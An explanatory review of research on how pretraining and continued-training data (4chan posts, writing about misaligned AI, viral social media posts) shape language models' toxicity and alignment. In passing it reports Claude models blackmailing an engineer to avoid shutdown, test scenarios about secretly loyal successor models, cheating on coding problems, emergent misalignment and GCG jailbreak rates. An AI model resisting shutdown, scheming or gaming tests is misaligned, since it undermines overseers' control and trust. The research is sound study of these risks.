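Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report related evidence from larger models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is the capital of which country, and measured how well a linear formula could reproduce the model's step from one item to the other. The formula worked reliably once the two items had appeared together about 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter one, regardless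 of when in training they did so. If hostility works the same way, larger models need fewer examples to form a clear direction. But three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and a fact about capitals is much narrower than a hostile manner.

### What the probes found

The Welch bound is of little use for a real language model because nobody knows how many concepts the model represents. Li and colleagues instead used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal activity. If a probe can easily distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones, the model represents the difference clearly.

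They trained a separate probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They used 8,960 ToxiGen statements with human labels and held out a fifth for testing. On average, probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points for the difference (p = 0.0002). The calculation appears to treat the heads as independent observations, although all the heads in one model come from the same training run.

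The average gain was small, at about one point. But the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy, and the researchers put more weight on the best heads because they later used those for steering.

They also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model, including "stupid" and "mock". Both lists also contain words for minorities, such as "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other. Steering away from such a direction might make a model less likely to mention these groups, which would probably lower its Perspective toxicity score.

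None of these tests measures entanglement, which is how much the toxicity direction overlaps with directions for other concepts. A probe shows only how well a model separates toxic text from other text. Developers also can't always change a model's behaviour by steering a concept that a probe can detect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), five families of factual concepts were present in the middle layer of a small Google model, but steering them there had no effect. Steering worked better when a concept's direction translated readily into output words. The comparison of 6 and 11 toxic words is therefore more relevant to steering than the probe accuracies, though much cruder.

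*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) gives the theory some support. It found that models become steerable for different concepts at different points in pretraining, as those concepts become easier to separate with a linear boundary. The study followed ordinary pretraining and did not vary the amount of any one kind of text.

### The reversal

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models for respectful and unbiased output. They also used activation steering at three strengths, shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxicity direction while the model wrote. In addition, they trained the models with SFT on general instructions, web questions and code, and with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences between answers. The table compares the clean model with the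 10% model. Loss is the average penalty per token on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
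| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was the more toxic of the two on both tests without treatment, but the less toxic after every treatment. The size of the reversal ranged from under two points on ToxiGen after SFT to 20 points after weak or medium steering.

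The DPO result matters most for ordinary assistants, because developers routinely use DPO and far fewer of them steer a model's activations. DPO lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than three. On RealToxicityPrompts, it lowered the 4chan model's score by 33 points and the clean model's by less than two. Much of the contrast therefore comes from DPO's small effect on the clean model, which the researchers do not explain. The 4chan model would have faced a harder comparison if DPO had made the clean model less toxic.

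More 4chan did not always help. These are the scores after post-training at each dose.

| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | ToxiGen after SFT | RealToxicityPrompts after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 38.2 | 26.4 |

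Without treatment, toxicity kept rising as the share of 4chan data increased to 20%. With treatment, the curves are U-shaped, with the lowest toxicity at 10% or 15%. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and then rose, but stayed below the clean model's. Roughly half of the gain from DPO had already appeared at 5%. That was the smallest non-zero share tested, so a developer can only guess what 0.5% or 1% would do.

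A clearer representation of toxicity cannot by itself explain the U shape. Li and colleagues used probes to compare the clean and 25% models, and the 25% model was harder to steer than the 10% one. They say too much toxic data can reduce steerability, but they do not identify the cause. The toxicity direction may stop getting clearer after a certain dose while the model's tendency to use it keeps growing.

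### The cost of strong steering

Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen in the 10% model, but it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23. This corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 14 to 25, where a perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. In the clean model, the same setting raised perplexity from 13 to 18. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, one would expect steering to raise perplexity less there than in the clean model, but it raised it more.

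The same nominal steering strength may affect one model more than the other, so comparing results at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better. With weak steering it scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears at the lower end of the scale, where the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88. The claim that 4chan data lets steering reduce toxicity with a smaller increase in loss therefore rests largely on ToxiGen. This problem does not arise with DPO, where the 4chan model had a large advantage on both tests at almost the same loss as the clean model.

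The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a method that automatically searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. It succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. Under strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. This last difference is 15 requests, small enough to be chance, and the attack measures willingness to help with harm rather than hostility towards a reader.

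### Whether it settles the question of filtering

Li and colleagues list among their contributions a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Elsewhere they call the 25% dose exaggerated and tell developers to find the right amount by experiment. The evidence better supports this more cautious position.

The models were small and trained on little text. Olmo 3's pretraining data is nearly 300 times as large as the clean text used here. Each mixture had two runs. The large DPO differences are probably real, since they form a smooth curve across several amounts of 4chan data, but the differences of one or two points after SFT are much less certain.

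All the hostile text also came from a single board, and 4chan differs from C4 in more than hostility, since its posts are short, informal and conversational. The researchers did not train another set of models with the same amount of text from a civil forum, which would help separate these influences. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a control of this kind. Removing every toxic sentence, 3.39% of a small corpus, significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. The study measured bias during pretraining, so its result is compatible with the 4chan experiment, in which untreated models also got worse as the amount of 4chan text rose.

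The dose is difficult to apply to ordinary corpora. Ten per cent is more than twice the share of GPT-2's training documents that Gehman and colleagues' classifier rated as toxic, and many of those documents were presumably milder than 4chan. But because the amount of clean text stayed constant, the share and the absolute amount of 4chan rose together, and the experiment can't show which matters. The thresholds Merullo and colleagues found were absolute counts. If the absolute amount matters for hostility too, a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would need only 0.04% comparably hostile text to match the 10% model's 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. Large models would then have enough hostile text to learn from even after fairly thorough filtering, and adding more would bring no benefit. If the share matters, hardly any developer's corpus comes near the useful range.

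Only Perspective was used to score the models' output, and it is poor at detecting polite hostility, which could favour the 4chan model. If training on 4chan mainly taught the model to swear and use slurs, DPO could remove such language fairly easily, and the scores would fall even if the output remained contemptuous. Human readers could check this by reading a few hundred continuations from each model.

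The post-training also differed from that of a commercial assistant. It used general-purpose SFT and DPO data, whereas commercial developers usually add examples specifically about abuse and dangerous requests, and often a long stage of reinforcement learning. With that much safety training, the apparent benefit of pretraining on 4chan might be too small to detect.

The most important missing test of durability is further training. Steering and prompting only mask the disposition, because the 10% model's ToxiGen score returns to 49.5 when they are switched off. SFT and DPO change the model's parameters, but the researchers did not then train the models on unrelated material and measure them again. They cite research in which DPO bypassed the machinery for toxic text without removing it, which is a reason to wonder whether the change would last. If further training made only the 4chan models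 hostile again, a developer who had added 4chan data would have lowered toxicity in ordinary use while increasing a hidden risk.

### Larger models and other kinds of harmful text

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the 4chan experiment with larger models. The closest studies use other kinds of text or measure something other than hostility.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) did include further training after pretraining. It compared 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on ordinary web data and another only on documents in the safest category of a six-point scale. Both were then trained on instructions that included safety examples, and finally fine-tuned on school mathematics. Afterwards, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safe-only model with 43.8%. Removing the unsafe text had made the model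 slightly less robust, perhaps because it had never learned what a harmful request looks like. However, the difference is a modest five percentage points, and the test measured whether the models refused harmful requests, not whether they insulted people.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports a similar result. Under ordinary sampling, the base model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe. But the models it was compared with had read harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals, rather than the raw text. The result shows that a model benefits from learning about harm, but leaves open whether it would benefit from 4chan.

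Filtering works well for some other purposes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data without text related to biological weapons. The models remained ignorant of the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it. To reconcile this with the 4chan results, the researchers suggest that exposure to bad text helps a model control general propensities, such as toxicity, but does not protect against precise knowledge. A model can form an insult from words that appear in thousands of harmless contexts, whereas it can learn a laboratory procedure only from the few documents that describe it. The suggestion is plausible, but the researchers present it as speculation and did not test it by training models on different amounts of hostile text.

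Evidence on general ability now covers a wider range of model sizes. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with and without the usual filters. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better when trained on everything, provided they went over the data enough times. This agrees with the nearly flat MMLU scores in the 4chan experiment. But the filters screened for language, repetition and general quality, and Mohri and colleagues did not measure how hostile the resulting models were.

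The same reversal has been seen once in a larger model, with a different kind of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where they made up about 1% of the data. The base model chose harmful actions somewhat more often than one trained on ordinary data, but less often after both had gone through identical SFT and DPO. They suggest that the early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, as in the 4chan models. They also report that other ways of adding such documents led to more misbehaviour even after post-training, so developers can't count on post-training to make bad examples harmless.

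## Models pretrained with more or less writing about misbehaving AI

Unlike 4chan posts, writing about dangerous AI describes the kind of character that an assistant will play. Novels, news reports and safety research include many accounts of AI systems that deceive their makers or turn on people. Developers pretrain a model on these accounts and then tell it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with more or less of this writing to test whether it changed how the models behaved in that role.

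### Why descriptions of AI might change an AI's behaviour

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives a reason to expect an effect. In this model, a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The characters include real and fictional AI systems, and the Assistant can draw on them. Each training example is, on this view, evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on a reply to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it.

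In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives an AI assistant an 80% chance of being decent, a 15% chance of being a polite schemer and a 5% chance of being a troll. The decent character and the schemer both answer an ordinary question politely 99% of the time, and the troll does so 30% of the time. After five polite training examples, the troll's probability falls to about 0.01%, while the schemer's rises slightly to 15.8%. Because the schemer is as polite as the decent character, training on polite answers leaves it about as probable as it was before post-training. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form of this account somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows why the probabilities a model starts with could matter.

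Tice and colleagues call those starting expectations the alignment prior, meaning the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model predicts for a given character, such as an AI assistant. Behaviour is "aligned" if it is what developers and users intend, and "misaligned" if it serves another goal at their expense, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If gloomy writing about AI worsens the prior and the finished assistant acts accordingly, Tice and colleagues call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

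Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can change what it does, even without examples. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of AI villains in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal, but the words they supplied already strongly suggested a villain.

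It is unclear how much of an AI assistant's behaviour comes from the Assistant character it is trained to play. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant the user would pose a harmless probability problem, and tails meant the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability. Claude was writing as the user, so post-training had affected more than what it writes as the Assistant.

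### Four versions of the same model

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and only the writing about AI differed.

- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents with a list of nearly 700 terms. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", were enough by themselves. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The list caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, including much friendly or neutral writing about AI, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
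- A third model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of its data, or 5.5 billion tokens.
- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus the same amount about aligned AI.

The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, film summaries and similar texts. In each, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and picks either the aligned or the misaligned option, with an explanation of why it avoided the other.

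Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test scenarios, each with two possible actions, based on texts about AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model itself. For 2,671 scenarios, the synthetic documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents per scenario in each direction. The other 1,503 were based on a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

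The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns cover the scenarios with matching documents, after identical SFT and DPO. "HHH" means the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training data | Base model, matched scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, HHH |
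|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

The filtered condition is the most relevant to ordinary web text, because it measures the effect of writing that people had actually published. Removing that writing lowered the base model's misaligned choices by 14 points on the matched scenarios and 18 on the others. A model that knew nothing about AI would guess and score 50%, so ignorance alone cannot explain this. But the unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers averaged over both orders of the answers, so such a tendency pulls a score towards 50% and may account for part of the gap.

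Adding stories of misaligned AI had a small effect. The score rose from 45% to 51% on scenarios that the documents covered, but both models scored 40% on the held-out ones. The extra documents may therefore have taught the model what AIs do in particular situations without worsening its general expectations of them. The effect may also have been small because web text already contains many descriptions of bad AIs, so another 1% added little new information.

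Training on stories of aligned AI had a far larger effect, which did carry over. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of these documents the AI considers the misaligned action before rejecting it, so the model learns what is at stake. The filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of an AI facing such a decision.

The effect may also have depended on how closely the documents resembled the test. The researchers tried adding general fiction about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, and it worked much less well. They suggest that long stories are mostly plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalize from a friendly companion to a decision about its own shutdown. The held-out scenarios came from a different book but had the same format and dealt with similar dangers, so the fall to 6% is good evidence that the effect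 extends to similar situations and weaker evidence that the model's character improved in general.

### What post-training changed

After training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs, the aligned-story model stayed at 9% with the HHH prompt, while the unfiltered model scored 34%, a gap of about 25 points. The benefit of filtering shrank more, from 14 points to 6 with the HHH prompt and to 4 without it. Further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code did not return the models to their earlier rates.

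Telling the models that they are AI assistants gave mixed support for the theory. When the system prompt said only "You are an AI assistant", the post-trained unfiltered model chose the misaligned option more often (41%, up from 35%), while the filtered model stayed at 31%. This is what one would expect if the unfiltered model had learned to associate AI with bad behaviour. But Llama 2 and two Olmo models, tested for comparison, chose the misaligned option less often after the same prompt, perhaps because their developers had trained them more thoroughly on how an AI assistant should behave.

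The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21% with the HHH prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this reversal to easier targeting in post-training, and their other experiments show that it depends on when the stories appear in training.

### Why timing matters

The researchers also trained two pairs of models with the synthetic documents added only late in training. For one pair, the documents were added only in midtraining, and for the other, in an extra billion tokens of continued pretraining at the very end. Both pairs trained on about 500 million tokens of these documents, a tenth or less of the amount used for the earlier models. The table shows the rates of misaligned choices on the matched scenarios, before post-training and after it with the HHH prompt. The unfiltered model's rates were 45% before and 34% after.

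| When the documents appeared | Misaligned AI, base | Misaligned AI, post-trained | Aligned AI, base | Aligned AI, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51 | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Midtraining only | 67 | 42 | 6 | 14 |
| Very end only | 74 | 43 | 1 | 9 |

Documents used late in pretraining changed the base models most, whether they made behavior better or worse. After post-training, the models trained on late stories of misaligned AI were still about nine points worse than the unfiltered model, and they were also worse on held-out scenarios (38% versus 31%). So a fairly small amount of text near the end of pretraining can leave a bad disposition that survives SFT and DPO.

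Tice and colleagues say they lack a clear explanation for these patterns. Easier targeting in post-training can't fully explain them, because the model trained on misaligned stories throughout was 16 points better than the midtraining-only model before post-training began. Its misalignment rate had fallen sharply early in midtraining, although the share of such stories in its training data had not changed.

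The drop in scores after post-training gives this idea some support. With a system prompt that only told the models they were AI assistants, post-training lowered the score of the model exposed throughout by 24 points and the scores of the two exposed late by 20 and 26, but lowered the unfiltered model's score by only 4. Any concentrated exposure to misaligned AI may have made the behaviour easier to train away, and the late-exposed models may have ended up worse because they started so high. The comparison doesn't prove this, because high scores also have more room to fall.

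The final part of base-model training deserves special attention from developers. An experiment that spreads hostile text evenly across pretraining could miss an effect that the same text would have had if concentrated at the end.

### How far to trust the numbers

Each condition had one training run, which cost about $35,000. The error bars show variation between prompt formats but not between repeated training runs. A 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation in a single run, but the difference between 45% and 51% could be. The unfiltered model's pretraining also came from an earlier project with nearly the same settings, so the added documents are not the only difference between it and the other models.

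In the test, a model chooses between two written options and never has to carry out a plan. It may choose the aligned option because it has learned which answer is presented as right in writing about AI. The researchers acknowledge that their scores measure propensities and do not show what a model would do when given tools and a long task.

The post-training probably changed the models' pretrained tendencies less than a company's would. Its safety examples mainly concerned dangerous requests and toxicity, while the scenarios were about deception, power and control. This mismatch may be why the aligned-story model got slightly worse after post-training when it had no system prompt. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily.

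Pretraining on stories about aligned AI also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition was consistently more resistant. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the aligned-story model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

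*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tries a different approach. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the model reads documents in which AIs behave unsafely only in a specially marked mode. This is meant to confine what the model later learns from bad examples to that mode. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues report that this can influence which properties spread, but that the result is sensitive to the training configuration and to cues in the context.

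### Replications and replies in 2026

In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of their misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

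On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but they differed less than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The order did not hold in tests that were less like the training documents. In most tests of chat behaviour, the model trained on stories about good AIs and the one trained on stories about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tests where the models acted on their own, such as coding problems they could solve only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment failures may make the issue more salient to a model, whether the stories end well or badly.

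Anthropic has reported more encouraging results. In one of its fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats. The paper argues that when a model had to act with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that post-training had improved the Claude character in particular.

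The researchers then trained base models on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Together, these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that models that started out more aligned remained more aligned than the others through reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that good examples help. The evidence that portrayals of villainous AIs in the pretraining data caused the blackmail is less direct, because the researchers did not train a model without them.

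The two companies' results are compatible because the companies used different documents and different reinforcement learning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the stories, whereas OpenAI's rewarded success at technical tasks.

Baines and colleagues examined what happens when later training contradicts the earlier text. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that do this according to a fair-minded charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the charter and saving money later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheaper crew reduced that rate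 to 13%.

In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so asking a model about its values would have missed the change in its behavior. Most conditions were run only once, and an invented charter is a much newer idea to a model than an evil robot, which appears in thousands of its training documents. Even so, the experiment shows that a small amount of contrary post-training can override a large amount of earlier training text.

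The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training affects a model's overall alignment much more than pretraining does. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the original study, has become more cautious about alignment pretraining. It wrote later in 2026 that the method is not a "one-size-fits-all solution" given the post-training that companies use, and it now works mainly on midtraining.

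### What carries over to hostility between people

Text about a kind of character can change what a base model predicts for that character, even when that text is only 1% of the training data, and the change can outlast SFT and DPO. The same mechanism probably applies to rudeness, so a model pretrained on many accounts of rude chatbots might well become a ruder chatbot.

The size of the effect does not apply to hostile online discourse, because a quarrel between two football fans does not describe how an AI behaves. Under the persona selection model, such a quarrel mainly teaches a language model to portray angry fans. The synthetic documents were also far more targeted than forum posts, since they described an AI in situations like those in the test and explained its choice.

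The study's personality tests suggest that the pretraining data had narrow effects. Stories of aligned AI lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on TRAIT, but the Big Five traits, including agreeableness, hardly differed between models. Post-training then removed most of the effect on the antisocial traits. Since a billion or more words about AI behavior barely changed how agreeable a model was, one should not assume that arguments among people would change it more, though the researchers did not test this because they never varied the amount of human hostility.

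Human hostility could still affect the Assistant indirectly. Marks and colleagues describe research on GPT-4o in which the internal feature with the strongest control over emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The model had apparently used what it learned from such characters to play an unpleasant assistant, though only after fine-tuning on harmful examples elicited this behavior.

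Post-training also covers open hostility much better than scheming, because almost every example conversation shows the Assistant being civil. This is strong evidence that the Assistant is not a troll, but almost no evidence that it is not scheming politely. Insults should therefore be easier to train away than the behaviour in Tice and colleagues' scenarios. Politely expressed contempt may be harder to remove, because it is compatible with many of the same civil examples.

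## Continued training of finished models on social media posts

Few researchers can afford to pretrain large models on different mixes of text. A cheaper method is to give a finished assistant more next-word training on social media posts and see what changes. Such an experiment is easy to control, but the exposure is short, as in the laboratory studies of violent games. The posts also come after everything else the model has learned, and Tice and colleagues found that text changed a base model most when it came late in training.

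### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, asked whether the kind of post that holds the attention of human readers harms models that train on it. They retrained four instruction-tuned models: Meta's Llama 3 8B and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They took the training text from a public collection of posts on X from 2021 to 2023.

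They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, M1, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, M2, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts regardless of popularity into junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays, and high-quality posts that inform or argue a point. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

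Each training set had about 1.2 million tokens, roughly 1/4,500 of the synthetic text that Tice and colleagues added to their pretraining data. Each model went through its training set three times. Because next-word training on posts makes an assistant worse at following instructions, the researchers then gave every model a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They also gave the original models the same SFT before testing them.

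The table shows how Llama 3 8B's scores changed under M1 as junk posts replaced control posts. "Reasoning" is accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when the model works step by step. "Long text" is the score on RULER, a test of finding information in long documents. "Harmful requests" is the risk score that GPT-4o gave the model's answers to AdvBench, a list of dangerous instructions. The last four rows are scores from TRAIT, the personality test. All scores run up to 100.

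| Llama 3 8B, M1 | Original | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long text | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmful requests (risk) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
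| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Reasoning got worse with every increase in junk. The fully junk-trained model answered without any reasoning in 84% of the questions it got wrong, which is not very surprising because it had just been trained on a million tokens of very short posts.

The psychopathy score fell by ten points between 20% and 50% junk, then more than doubled by 80%. The paper gives one score per mixture, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of this. But the scores at 0% and 20% junk differ by less than a point on all four traits, which would be odd if chance differences were large.

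Under M2, the personality scores do not follow the dose at all.

| Llama 3 8B, M2 | Original | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 9.3 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 82.0 |

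Psychopathy was lowest at 80% junk and highest at 100%. The model trained only on junk was also the most agreeable of the five, which is hard to reconcile with high psychopathy in a single character.

### How much of the change comes from retraining at all

The main objection to the personality results is that control posts alone raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, as the first two columns of the M1 table show. Junk added another 36 points, so about half of the total rise came from the control posts, which were long and had no likes. The Alpaca examples can't explain this rise, because the original model had trained on them too.

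Xing and colleagues are aware of this, and compare the model trained on junk posts with one trained on control posts rather than with the original model. That comparison is fair, but comparing the junk-trained model's score of 75.7 with the original model's 2.2 makes the effect of the junk look twice as large as it is.

Continued pretraining may have weakened the effects of Meta's post-training. If SFT had lowered Llama 3's antisocial traits as it did Llama 2's, training on a few million tokens of any text might partly restore the higher score from before SFT. Some of the rise may also come from random answering. Half of the answers to each TRAIT question count as psychopathic, so a model choosing at random would score about 50. But random answering cannot explain a score of 75.7, and the model was not answering at random in general, since its conscientiousness stayed close to 90 in every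 M1 mixture.

Retraining can also push the scores the other way. In Qwen 3 4B, training on the control posts, which were unpopular tweets, lowered the psychopathy score from 21.5 to 0.8 and raised agreeableness from 55.9 to 81.8. These changes don't show that the tweets improved the model's character. The original model scored between 40 and 60 on several traits, so the questionnaire may have suited it badly before the retraining.

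The revised paper reports two further controls for Llama, one trained on the web pages of C4 and the other on randomly chosen posts.

| Llama 3 8B | Original | M1 control | C4 | Random posts | M1 junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Long text | 93.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Harmful requests (risk) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Retraining Llama on ordinary web pages (C4) lowered its reasoning score by 10.6 points, a little over half the drop caused by junk. On the other two tests, C4 did much less harm than junk, but random tweets did nearly as much. Ordinary tweets therefore seem to be bad training material for an assistant, and the most viral ones somewhat worse. Xing and colleagues give no personality scores for these two controls. Without a psychopathy score for the C4 model, we can't tell how much of the jump to 39.7 is due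 to social media.

The size of the damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At ten times the usual rate, the long-text score was 40.3 after control posts and 11.6 after junk. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6, so a gap remained but both models still worked well. The models also learned much less about the posts at this lower rate.

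### Why a g over four models is not a g over people

Llama changed far more than the other models. These are the psychopathy scores for all four under M1.

| Model | Original | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

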